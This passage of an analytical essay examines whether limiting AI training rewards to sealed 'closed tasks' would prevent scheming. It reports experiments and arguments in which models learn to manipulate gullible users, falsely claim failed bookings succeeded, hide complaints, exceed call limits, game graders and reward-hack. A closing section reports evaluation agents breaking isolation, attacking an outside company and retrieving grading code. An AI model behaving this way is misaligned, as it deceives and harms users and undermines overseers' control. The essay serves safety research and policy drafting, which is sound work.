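*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on training methods, accordingly treats removing failures as a form of reward-weighted training. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that such fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective when rewards are sparse. Setting x = π(τ)/μ(τ) in the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x gives an expected reward for the new model of at least J(π) plus a constant, so raising J(π) raises this lower bound.

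Suppose the shop's agent is pushy in 20% of its chats with customers. Half of the pushy chats end in a purchase, compared with a tenth of the others. The firm keeps only the chats that led to a purchase and trains the agent to imitate them. About 56% of those chats are pushy, so an agent that copies them faithfully will be pushy just as often. A second round raises the share to 86%, although nobody has defined a reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) expects manipulation to emerge whatever the training method, because imperfect feedback causes it. The paper's preliminary trials of expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on its own best attempts, gave results similar to those of its main method.

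Developers also use customers' reactions to choose between versions of a model. In an A/B test, randomly chosen groups of users receive different versions and the developer compares the results. Nie and colleagues tested every model update for a week, typically giving each version 10% of traffic, and measured how many users engaged and how much. They also chose between two reinforcement-learning methods partly on this basis. At OpenAI, some expert testers thought the April 2025 update felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it liked it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that users in the tests also kept coming back. A list of banned metrics could easily miss return visits. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks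 as measures of success, but says that the company pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly.

A single choice between two versions conveys at most one bit of information about customers, whereas a reward model can be trained on millions of their reactions. Repeated selection is more worrying. Krueger and colleagues trained simple programs on a game in which a program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Programs that learned only from the current round ignored the later benefit, as intended. The researchers then added an outer procedure that regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth of the programs with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though each still learned from one round at a time. In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made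 readers' interests change faster and further. These were toy experiments, but they suggest that a developer who limits every episode to an hour and then selects versions on monthly revenue could bring back some of the long-range incentive that the limit was meant to remove.

### Christiano's objection to "no RL"

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in 2023 against drawing the line at reinforcement learning. In the discussion under *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, another participant favoured laws against advanced reinforcement learning. Christiano agreed that a line that is easy to see and enforce might be worth having, but he thought "no RL" would be ineffective because developers could still plan against a learned model, predict which actions would earn a high reward, or use expert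 iteration. To stop all of this, a regulator would have to monitor every use of AI closely, not only training runs. He thought a limit on model size would be much easier to enforce, and he preferred smaller models with process-based training to larger ones that only imitate people.

A restriction to closed tasks avoids part of this objection because it can be defined by the source of the signal instead of the algorithm. Training on chats that ended in a purchase breaks such a rule whether the developer calls it reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. Best-of-n selection is harder to cover because it happens in the finished product, where an inspector who examines only training runs will not see it. Whether to leave it out depends on the danger the drafter has in mind. Best-of-n changes no weights, so it cannot give the chatbot new motives, and a drafter concerned with scheming could reasonably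 accept the gap. Given Chai's results, a drafter trying to protect users from flattery would need to cover best-of-n too.

The other participant raised a difficulty with process-based training that also affects which rewards count as closed. If an overseer discusses a proposed action with a large group of people or AI assistants before scoring it, the model has in a sense already acted, with the group as its environment. An engineer who reads a code change alone is clearly judging a step, but one who shows a sales pitch to 500 colleagues and counts the votes is running something close to a market test.

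### A sample definition

A drafter could begin with this wording:

> A developer may use the results of a model's actions to train it, to choose between versions of it or to rank its outputs only if the actions took place in an environment that the developer can fully restore and that affects no real person. By the end of the episode, a fixed program that the model cannot alter must score the result against a stated condition for completing the task. No score may depend on the recorded or predicted behaviour of customers, users or audiences, whether directly, through a fitted model or through the selection of data.

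The definition forbids some things that few people would want to forbid. The *K2-Horizon* search agent does not count as closed because its developers cannot restore the live web to an earlier state. Office work graded against a rubric does not count either, which would rule out much current training. Read literally, the definition would also have stopped OpenAI from withdrawing its flattering update, because the company went back to an older version partly in response to how people reacted to the new one. The rule therefore needs an exception for withdrawing a harmful model. It is also unclear whether the rule allows ordinary maintenance. If an engineer writes a new unit test because customers complain that discount codes fail, the test might count as depending on the customers' behaviour.

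The definition is too permissive in other cases. A developer could fill a simulated shop with customers who follow a fixed script and give the agent full marks for reaching £10,000 in sales. This task would count as closed because the environment resets, a program does the scoring and the task has an end, but the agent still learns to sell. The definition also doesn't limit the length of an episode, so it permits a proof that takes several days.

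Meta's main reward is even harder to classify. It came from trained annotators who compared replies and picked the more engaging one. The definition covers this reward only if an annotator's opinion counts as a prediction of how users will behave. If it does, the developer could instead ask annotators which reply is "better" and might get much the same rankings.

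## Testing the claim that open-world rewards lead to scheming

Supporters of restricting outcome-based training to closed tasks argue in detail that ordinary customer feedback can lead to scheming. Researchers have since trained models to please users, shoppers and voters. Those models learned to lie and manipulate, but it is much less clear that they acquired long-term goals.

### How a short task could produce a long-term goal

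The argument came out of a disagreement in 2022. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman expected most of AI's usefulness to come from systems with short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, where people can judge the finished work on its merits. They thought extra intelligence would not help much with running a company over many years, because the world is too chaotic. They accepted that short-term systems carry risks, but thought they could not, by design, aim to take over the world.

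Paul Christiano agreed in the comments that short, well-defined work would probably suit AI best, but he doubted that developers could keep their systems' goals short. He gave the example of a business that wants an AI system to write good code. The business can review the code without running it, or it can run the code and see what users report in the first hour. Christiano expected many businesses to end up running the code, because doing so is a very useful way to judge an engineer and becomes more useful as the engineer's skill outgrows the reviewer's.

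Rewarding a system for good reports would favour any behaviour that produces them. That includes writing code that works, but also writing code that hides signs of trouble, alters logs, deletes complaints or manipulates users. The system needs no long-term plan for any of this, since the reward comes within the hour. Christiano thought small cases of tampering were likely and not a big deal. He gave a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem soon enough to matter if developers kept using roughly the techniques of the time. He called this a wild guess, and it covered only tampering, not scheming or catastrophe.

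Training meant to correct bad behavior could itself give a model long-term goals. Suppose the web shop's agent hides the complaint button, and the owner finds out three weeks later when customers telephone. The developer labels the episode as a bad example and trains on it. The model may learn not to tamper with complaints, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that the developer will later discover. The training data fit both lessons equally well. If the model learns the second, it is taking account of events three weeks away, even though its task lasted an hour.

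Some invented numbers show why punishment doesn't settle the matter. Let an honest fix earn an average score of 0.7 from the first hour's reports, and let hiding the button raise the score to 0.9. If the developer later discovers the trick with probability q and subtracts a penalty P, the trick is worth

0.9 − qP

on average, and it beats honesty whenever q is below 0.2/P. With a penalty of 1, training discourages tricks that the developer discovers more than 20% of the time and encourages the rest. A penalty of 10 lowers the line to 2% without removing it. A model that can predict what the developer will find over the next few weeks therefore scores better than one that can't.

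Christiano compared this to overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples without learning the rule behind them. He said the same thing could happen even if nobody trained on the late discoveries. Suppose 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. The short-term systems tamper whenever doing so helps them within the hour. Their owners eventually notice and replace them, and the systems with long-term goals remain. He feared that developers would keep removing the failures they could correct until only those they couldn't correct were left.

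A rule that limits episode length therefore does little if the developer can change the score weeks later. The rule could also forbid late re-scoring, but then developers could not train against tampering they discover later, although most people would want them to. A closed domain avoids much of this difficulty because, once the developer resets the sealed copy of the shop, nothing the agent did there can affect what a customer says three weeks later. The agent could still learn to hide a trick from an engineer who reads the records afterwards, but it would have to do all the hiding during the episode.

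Christiano also described a route to scheming that doesn't involve open-world rewards. A model that had somehow acquired a long-term goal would have a reason to score well on any task, because a good score would make training less likely to change the goal. He gave this about a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that resists simple fixes. The model would have the same reason whether it was scored on unit tests or on revenue, so a restriction to closed tasks would not remove the problem.

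### Who pays for tampering

One participant in the discussion objected that Christiano's story requires businesses to ignore the danger he described. A factory can release carbon dioxide and leave other people to suffer the harm. A firm whose AI system fakes its reports is more like a firm with a dishonest employee or careless accounts, and firms already spend a lot to avoid both. Tampering could persist only if the systems concealed it so well that managers expected no loss from it. Cursor makes the related claim that real users expose cheating in its own training.

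Another participant thought that most of the harm would fall on society. In their scenario, AI systems start committing something like accounting fraud, and developers find that punishing the fraud makes it stop. Regulators then require every developer to do the same. Visible failures decline, and few people want to hear that some models may only have learned to hide the fraud. Each firm acts reasonably from its own point of view, much as people do when they overuse antibiotics.

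Christiano accepted that dangerous tampering would almost certainly cost firms something. But he pointed out that when a problem is common enough to affect profits, developers can often remove it quickly with more training. This weakens the objection a good deal, because more training on discovered cases may itself give the model longer-term goals, and a firm that loses money to tampering will start that training sooner. The objection would be stronger if firms also lost money to tampering they had not yet discovered and spent heavily on finding its cause.

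Barak's alternative defence was to stop training once the system is in use. An AI engineer would then be like a consultant who arrives with thousands of years of experience and doesn't need to learn from the client's reactions. Separate systems would write, test and review the code, each with its own simple measure of success. Christiano replied that a model in use keeps behaving as it was trained to, and that if it began to tamper, its owner would be tempted to retrain it. He added that the testing and reviewing systems might aim only to look good that day. He compared their human overseers to people who know nothing about software but have to settle arguments between Amazon's senior engineers.

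Christiano and Barak disagreed less than this suggests. Christiano was fairly optimistic that a system of mutual checks could work, even somewhat beyond human ability. He said he would agree with a 75% chance that the problem never becomes serious under current methods, but that 99% would be hard to defend. Barak declined to give a probability.

### Rewards that depend on visible behaviour

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that almost every reward in use would eventually lead to scheming. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the model visibly does or on the state of the world. One example is a penalty for lying, which applies only when somebody detects the lie. Training therefore rewards honesty some of the time, but it always rewards a motive to break the rules only when nobody will notice. Byrnes expects a sufficiently powerful learner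 to end up with that motive. It would then take any safe opportunity to copy itself out of the laboratory, because an escaped copy with money and computing power could help it towards almost any goal.

Byrnes argues that a developer might not be able to train this motive away by offering fake opportunities and punishing models that take them. He gives the example of a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished after several escape attempts. The punishments taught the prisoner which attempts fail, but he still wants to leave, so he escapes when a riot leaves the gate open and the guards dead.

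In the comments, Rohin Shah objected that Byrnes assumed an AI system would be perfect at cheating but flawed at helping to catch cheating. Shah argued that the overseers only have to be good enough that the model can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes rewrote the passage and accepted that AI overseers might stop a model of similar ability from going very far, but still held that any gap in their oversight would teach the model to look for gaps.

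This argument gives only limited support for a restriction. A unit test and a reviewer's approval are both behaviorist rewards, so the argument gives no direct reason to permit them while forbidding revenue as a reward. Byrnes was also thinking mainly of a future kind of AI that learns as a brain does. The argument applies to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, which Byrnes did not think was true in 2025. The most useful part for someone drafting a restriction is Byrnes's suspicion, mentioned as an aside, that training on verifiable rewards has done limited damage so far partly because the model is confined to a closed environment during each episode. Byrnes warns that developers may give up this confinement to gain capability.

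### Whether goals outlast the training episode

In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Shah agreed that developers could easily train a model to deceive without meaning to, and said this might even be likely. But Shah said they won't run reinforcement learning over year-long episodes, and put the length at "a week or a month at most". On this view, the natural prediction is a model that takes every chance to raise its score within that time. Seizing power would help a model only if its goals reached much further ahead. The episode summary by Wiblin, the interviewer, gives the figure as "a week at most", so a rule that copied it would set a stricter limit than the one Shah described.

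Shah accepted that deception learned on short tasks might spread to long ones, and knew of no argument that rules this out. So Shah, Christiano and Byrnes all accept that scheming is possible, but Shah disagrees with the other two about how likely it is. The o3 result roughly fits Shah's prediction, since that model was pursuing the grade on its current task.

Shah had made a similar argument to Byrnes a year earlier. There is some longest gap between an action and a reward that depends on it, and Shah argued that a model should seek power only if doing so helps it within that gap, which is currently short. Byrnes replied that nothing ties how far ahead a planner looks to its training history. Byrnes's ten-year-old son, for example, has a thirty-year career plan. The reply was about brain-like AI, and Byrnes made weaker claims about language models trained on verifiable rewards. But language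 models have some of the ability needed for long-term planning. As Christiano noted, they learn by predicting the next word and still understand a good deal about how events unfold over years. Nobody has established whether training on short tasks also keeps their aims short-term.

By Shah's reasoning, a developer who re-scores old episodes has a longer T than the timetable suggests. If the shop's agent works for an hour and its developer penalizes tampering it discovers three weeks later, T is three weeks. Training episodes may also get longer. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that its long-running models may act on their own for days or even weeks. OpenAI was describing models in use and did not give the length of their training episodes, but a developer that sells week-long work has a reason to train for it.

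### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' approval. They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. The model talked with users simulated by other language models about personal problems, travel and restaurant bookings, risky choices and politics. The researchers then trained it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, using them as good and bad examples, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

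At first, the model behaved well in almost every case. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging people to act on harmful impulses. It told a chef with a history of heroin addiction that a small dose was a great idea before a critic's visit, and it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of medication would probably make little difference. In the booking conversations, the software sometimes returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through anyway.

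The researchers then made only 2% of users in the personal-problem conversations gullible, and gave the model notes on each user's character. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gullible users and to give everyone else sensible advice. Gupta's calculation predicts this outcome for a model that can tell who is gullible. The problem is also hard to find, because an auditor who samples a hundred conversations at random will see about two with gullible users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language could not distinguish this model from the original.

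Researchers tried two remedies that bear on Christiano's argument. In one, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This improved the model's scores on the safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the personal-problem conversations. In the other, a second language model read each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. This stopped the chatbot from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to talk people out of booking, which the filter often missed. For example, when the software failed during a request for a film-festival pass, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

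The booking result demonstrates half of Christiano's mechanism on a small scale. The researchers removed the behaviour that their filter could recognise, and the model learned a substitute that the filter missed. The result doesn't demonstrate the other half, because the filter judged each conversation before training, so the model gained nothing by considering what someone might discover weeks later. Most runs rewarded only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but training at that length was unstable, so this is weak evidence about long horizons.

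The researchers also gave some models a hidden scratchpad to reason in. Some of the reasoning was consistent with strategic manipulation. More often, the models justified whatever training had rewarded, which looks more like rationalisation than a concealed plan.

No real person took part in any of this training. A rule requiring only a sandbox would have allowed all of it, including the runs that taught a chatbot to pick out gullible users. The sample definition in the previous section would have forbidden it, because language models supplied the ratings.

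### Sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, asked whether competition for customers, voters and readers has a similar effect. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each wrote pairs of sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates or social-media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who chose the message they preferred from each pair. El and Zou trained each model to imitate the winning messages. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for falsehoods and other harmful content.

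The before-and-after figures below are for the text feedback method and show the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged. The last two columns give the average relative change across both models and both methods. Members of the first audience were described by life stories, and those of the second only by demographic details such as age, income and education.

| Behaviour | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after | Change, first audience | Change, second audience |
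|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist campaign language | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour online | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 | +71.1% | +9.2% |

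The paper is best known for its relative figures, especially a 188.6% rise in disinformation alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. That rise was from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts, but disinformation fell among Llama's posts. Qwen misrepresented the product in about nine of 1,024 sales pitches before training and about thirteen after. Some of the falsehoods were slight. One sales pitch called a watch case silicone when the product description gave no material, and one news post gave a death toll of 80 when the source article said at least 78.

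The abstract's other comparisons mix results from different training runs. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the paper's tables show that those figures come from different training methods. When Llama was trained to imitate winning pitches, it gained 6.3 percentage points in head-to-head contests and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. When it was trained with text feedback, it gained 5.9 points and its misrepresentation rose by 14.0%. The election comparison combines one model's vote gain with the other's disinformation figure. Qwen's sales performance hardly improved, yet its misrepresentation rose by 40% to 57%, so some of the increase may come from fine-tuning itself and not from pressure to sell.

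Results from the second audience weaken the finding further. Counting each model and training method separately, harmful behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the first audience and in 13 of 20 with the second. Populism and misrepresentation rose with both. El and Zou acknowledge that the findings on disinformation and unsafe encouragement depend on how they describe the audience. The safest reading is that training on an audience's choices tends to make these models somewhat more populist and a little less accurate about products, even when they are instructed to be truthful.

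El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to its advantage with simulated shoppers, so the persuasion it learned in simulation carried over to people. This matters for any rule that treats a simulated market as harmless because nobody gets hurt during training. El and Zou also note that real users might notice and punish invented claims, so training on real customers could have a milder effect.

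Every task in the study was a single message, so the model had no later opportunity to prepare for, and the checks covered only harmful text. To test the claim about scheming, researchers would have to punish tampering that they discover long after the episode, then see whether the model gives up some reward now for an advantage later. The cooperation game that Krueger and colleagues used would be one way to measure this. Neither *Moloch's Bargain* nor the experiments on user ratings measured it.

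### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 involved real users, at a time when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI later acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. Its tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured flattery. Before withdrawing the update, staff tried to limit the damage by changing the model's standing instructions.

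The thumbs-up reward described earlier was only one of several changes in the April update. OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data, and it thought each change might have contributed. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a syndicated New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving strange emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The Decoder, reporting on the same investigation, says that nine people were hospitalised and three died. The April update can't explain everything that happened to them. The episode is good evidence that a chatbot built to please can harm people, but weaker evidence that one reward was responsible.

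The flattery by OpenAI's model provides no sign of scheming. It was obvious to users within days, and OpenAI could remove it by restoring the old version. This fits Shah's account, which predicts a model that collects approval as quickly as it can.

OpenAI's response fits Christiano's account better. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would change how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August, it said it was improving how it measured usefulness over the long term, not only whether people liked an answer in the moment. This is a sensible reaction to flattery, but it is also the step Christiano worried about, in which a developer replaces a failed short-term measure with one that takes in later events. OpenAI did not explain whether long-term satisfaction would become a reward in training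 or only help staff choose between versions. If it became a reward, a model could raise its score by making people depend on it.

A rule that limits only episode length would therefore allow ratings given in the moment, which appear to have encouraged the flattery, and forbid the longer measurements that OpenAI adopted to correct it. A restriction to closed tasks would rule out both as training rewards, so the developer would need another way to teach a chatbot when to disagree with its user.

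## Checking the permitted tasks for hazards of their own

Rewards based on users' reactions can teach a chatbot to flatter and manipulate people. A restriction to closed tasks would remove those rewards, but developers would probably train more on the unit tests, proof checkers and cloned websites it still allowed. Training on closed tasks can also teach an agent to break rules stated in its instructions, and a large model at OpenAI became more responsive to its grader as training went on.

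### Closed tasks that reward rule-breaking

A reward that accurately measures useful work can still favour an agent that ignores its instructions. Suppose the web shop's agent has to process a batch of orders and may make at most nine calls to a paid outside service. The service accepts calls beyond that limit, and each extra call gets more work done. If the reward counts only finished work, training favours exceeding the limit.

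Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built hundreds of small exercises like this. In each one, an agent can finish the job while obeying the rules, but some way of breaking them earns more than any way of obeying them. If V(τ) is the score of a complete attempt τ, and C is the set of attempts that obey the rules, the conflict is

max V(τ) for τ in C < max V(τ) for τ outside C.

The agent can't edit the rules, the checks or the reference answers, and the exercises involve no real customers. The sample definition given earlier would probably permit the exercise with paid calls.

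Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on these exercises. The instructions stated the limits throughout. One copy of the model was trained on the task reward alone, and another lost a point whenever its record contained a violation. Each figure below comes from 48 attempts at the exercise with paid calls.

| Result | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
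| Broke the limit and outscored every honest approach | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Finished without breaking a rule | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of work done when extra calls were allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward made the model better at the work, but also much more likely to exceed its authority. A test of the finished work wouldn't reveal the second change, and a developer who saw only the last row would conclude that the training had gone very well.

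In another exercise with a faulty check, the model had to repair software and publish reports on the software's condition, and the reward depended on the reports. Training brought the reported score close to the maximum, while the model did less actual repair.

Rule-breaking also spread when most of the training tasks gave the model no reason to break rules. Shen compared a training set made up entirely of conflicts with one in which they were a quarter of the tasks. After the same amount of training, the model gained from violations in 81.3% of attempts with the first set and 18.8% with the second. But when Shen kept training on the mixed set, the rate reached 97.9% after 128 updates. Removing most of the conflicts therefore delayed the rule-breaking but did not prevent it.

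The penalty worked because it was larger than the gain from cheating. It has to satisfy

λ > V_s − V_c,

where λ is the penalty, V_s is the best score available to a rule-breaker and V_c is the best score available to an honest agent. In one pair of cases, the penalty-trained model made 9 outside requests and completed 0.708 of the work under a strict limit, then made 17 and completed all of it under a looser one. If those were the best possible scores, any penalty above 0.292 would make the strict limit worth obeying. That assumes a check that catches every violation, as Shen's did. A less reliable check would need a larger penalty, as in the example of the hidden complaint button.

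The penalty's effect carried over to unfamiliar work. In a set of exercises about releasing a finished product, the owner changed the evidence requirements partway through. The model trained on task reward alone finished 53.1% of these without a violation, compared with 89.1% for the model trained with the penalty. The penalty helped less when a model had already learned to cheat. Shen hasn't tested whether the penalty changes larger models as much, and larger models may start out safer.

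### Why safety survived in another experiment

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) had more reassuring results in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. When versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 or 32 billion weights learned mathematics or coding from verifiable rewards, they became better at reasoning while their safety stayed the same or improved. To measure safety, the researchers gave the models 1,418 unsafe requests from five collections, covering hate speech, physical danger and other harms, and two automatic graders judged the replies.

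This is compatible with Shen's result because Cho and colleagues tested whether a model would answer a harmful request, whereas Shen tested whether an agent would break a rule while doing a harmless job. A shop agent could refuse to write hate speech and still make seventeen calls when its owner had allowed nine.

The theory in the same paper helps explain both results. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point during reinforcement learning. With such a penalty, the ideal trained model gives each kind of answer r the probability

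p*(r) = p(r) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z.

Here p(r) is the starting probability, g(r) is the chance that this kind of answer succeeds, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 10% of the agent's attempts break a rule before training. If rule-breaking attempts succeed 90% of the time and honest attempts succeed 70% of the time, then with β at 0.1 the ideal trained model breaks the rule in about 45% of attempts. If both kinds of attempt succeed equally often, the rule-breaking share stays at 10%.

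Cho and colleagues turn this into a limit on how far safety can change:

change in safety ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w],

where s is the safety of an answer and w is exp(g/β), the factor by which training favours it. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and training leaves average safety where it was. That is plausible for school mathematics and hate speech. In Shen's exercises, success and rule-breaking go together by design.

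The same principle applies to traits that nobody would classify as safe or unsafe. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success, but substitutes reward for reproductive success. In a toy experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet a trait that tended to accompany good actions still spread. A trait that accompanied bad actions became rarer, and one that none of the available actions displayed did not change.

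Sealing an environment doesn't change this covariance. A reviewer therefore has to ask what else the high-scoring attempts have in common, which the five tests for a closed domain don't cover.

Part of the answer is available before training starts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model called Beam, predicts the course of a behaviour from how common it is beforehand and how much reward it brings. If a fraction π of attempts show the behaviour, and their average advantage is Ā, each batch of training pushes it by

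Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose attempts with the behaviour score g standard deviations above the others. Because advantages average zero within a group, Ā equals (1 − π)g. A profitable trick that appears in one attempt in ten therefore gets about ninety times the initial push of an equally profitable trick that appears in one in a thousand. The Beam team found that its starting model gave some indication of later behaviour, but that reinforcement learning could change the frequencies dramatically. A low rate of cheating before training is helpful, though it isn't enough if cheating pays well.

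### Models that learn what the grader wants

Training can also change why a model does the work. Højmark and colleagues ran their promise-breaking test on an earlier version from the same o3 training run. The invented documents about the grader changed how often that version broke its promise by only 16 percentage points (40% against 24%), compared with 78 points for the late version.

The late version already broke the promise in roughly 87% of cases before it saw any documents. The documents favouring task completion barely changed its behaviour, while those favouring honesty made it behave much better. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader than that a false belief made the model dishonest.

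A promise is an unusual thing to put in a coding exercise, so Højmark and colleagues also used differences that hardly matter, such as whether Python code puts text in single or double quotation marks. One set of documents said that the grader preferred single marks and users preferred double, and another set said the opposite. The researchers ran similar conflicts involving OpenAI's leadership and a fictitious EU law. They calculated

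gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂),

where R₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader likes it and the other party doesn't, R₂ is the rate when their preferences are reversed, and logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in conflicts involving the grader rose between the early and late versions of the model, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The gap changed little in conflicts between the other parties, which suggests that the model hadn't simply become more suggestible. The training run may also have included rewards that a restriction would forbid, so the results can't be attributed to closed tasks alone. But the researchers found the effect in automatically graded coding, which is the most obvious candidate for permitted training.

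In a separate experiment, versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted their behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. This makes a faulty unit test more worrying, because the damage may extend beyond one bad habit to how the model treats graders in general.

Højmark and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in which training on reward hacking led to misaligned behaviour in situations unlike the training tasks. They also discuss inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model then has less reason to learn to defy its instructions whenever a shortcut would earn reward. They describe this as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

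Penalties can also backfire when the monitor misses some of the cheating. Instead of penalizing detected hacks, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, direct what the model learns from them into a separate set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented hacks, including some that the monitors couldn't detect, while the models still learned the intended task. These results aren't enough to assume that the method works on a model the size of o3.

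Training on verifiable rewards may not generally make models seek reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. A single attempt on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect. But the failed replication does give drafters a reason to require measurements of each model instead of presuming that permitted training is harmless or corrupting.

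### Whether a narrower range of tasks helps

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why traits become more common in training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

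Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts. If it spreads them over 1,000 exercises instead of ten, the model gets ten chances to learn the skills each exercise needs, rather than 1,000. But working out how the grader assigns marks might be useful in every exercise, so the model gets 10,000 chances to practise that in either case.

A simpler model in *Physics of RL* shows what the prediction depends on. The expected reward in an environment is

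p · S + (1 − p) · L,

where p is the chance that the model reasons about reward, S is its average score when it does, and L is its average score when it doesn't. Training raises p as long as S is higher than L. It also raises L, as the model gets better at the ordinary work. If L catches up while p is still tiny, reward-seeking never takes hold. Adding environments helps reward-seeking win this race if the habit transfers well between them and ordinary skills don't. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more variety it needs.

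Those assumptions may not always hold. Arithmetic and careful debugging also transfer between tasks, and neither involves thinking about a grader. A model may also need ordinary skill before its guesses about the grader are useful.

If the prediction is right, a rule that narrows the range of training tasks should make reward-seeking somewhat less likely. But a restriction to closed tasks wouldn't necessarily narrow the range by much, because it limits where rewards come from but not the number of environments. A developer could replace one experiment on real shoppers with a thousand programming exercises and end up with more variety than before.

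Reward-seeking might also work better on the replacement tasks. Højmark and colleagues chose to test coding partly because its environments often contain clear signs of what the grader checks. In one example, a version of o3 found a grading file in its sandbox and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it. Looking for such a file helps in many coding exercises, but it doesn't help predict whether shoppers will come back next month.

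The prediction also assumes fixed computing power for closed training, but a developer that gave up open-world training could use the freed computing power for more closed training. The o3 results suggest that this would strengthen the model's attention to its grader. A drafter who wanted the benefit of narrow training would have to limit the variety of tasks directly, perhaps by requiring separate models for separate kinds of work. But many developers now train specialist models and merge them, as Lambert and Timbers describe, and it is unclear whether merging would bring reward-seeking back.

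### Environments that turned out not to be closed

All of this assumes that a sealed environment stays sealed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Shen, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks when they got past the network isolation and entered other organisations' systems.

The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI said, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), that five agents had also run commands on its own research computers, changed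 evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

The agents affected a real company, and some of them reached the grading system, though the evaluation might have looked like a closed domain on paper. The developer couldn't undo the break-in by resetting the sandbox.

The incident happened in an evaluation, so it isn't evidence that closed training taught the agents to do this. But a developer could make the same isolation mistake during training, and the consequences might last longer. If an agent broke out, found the grading code and used it to get full marks, the next update would make all of those actions more likely.

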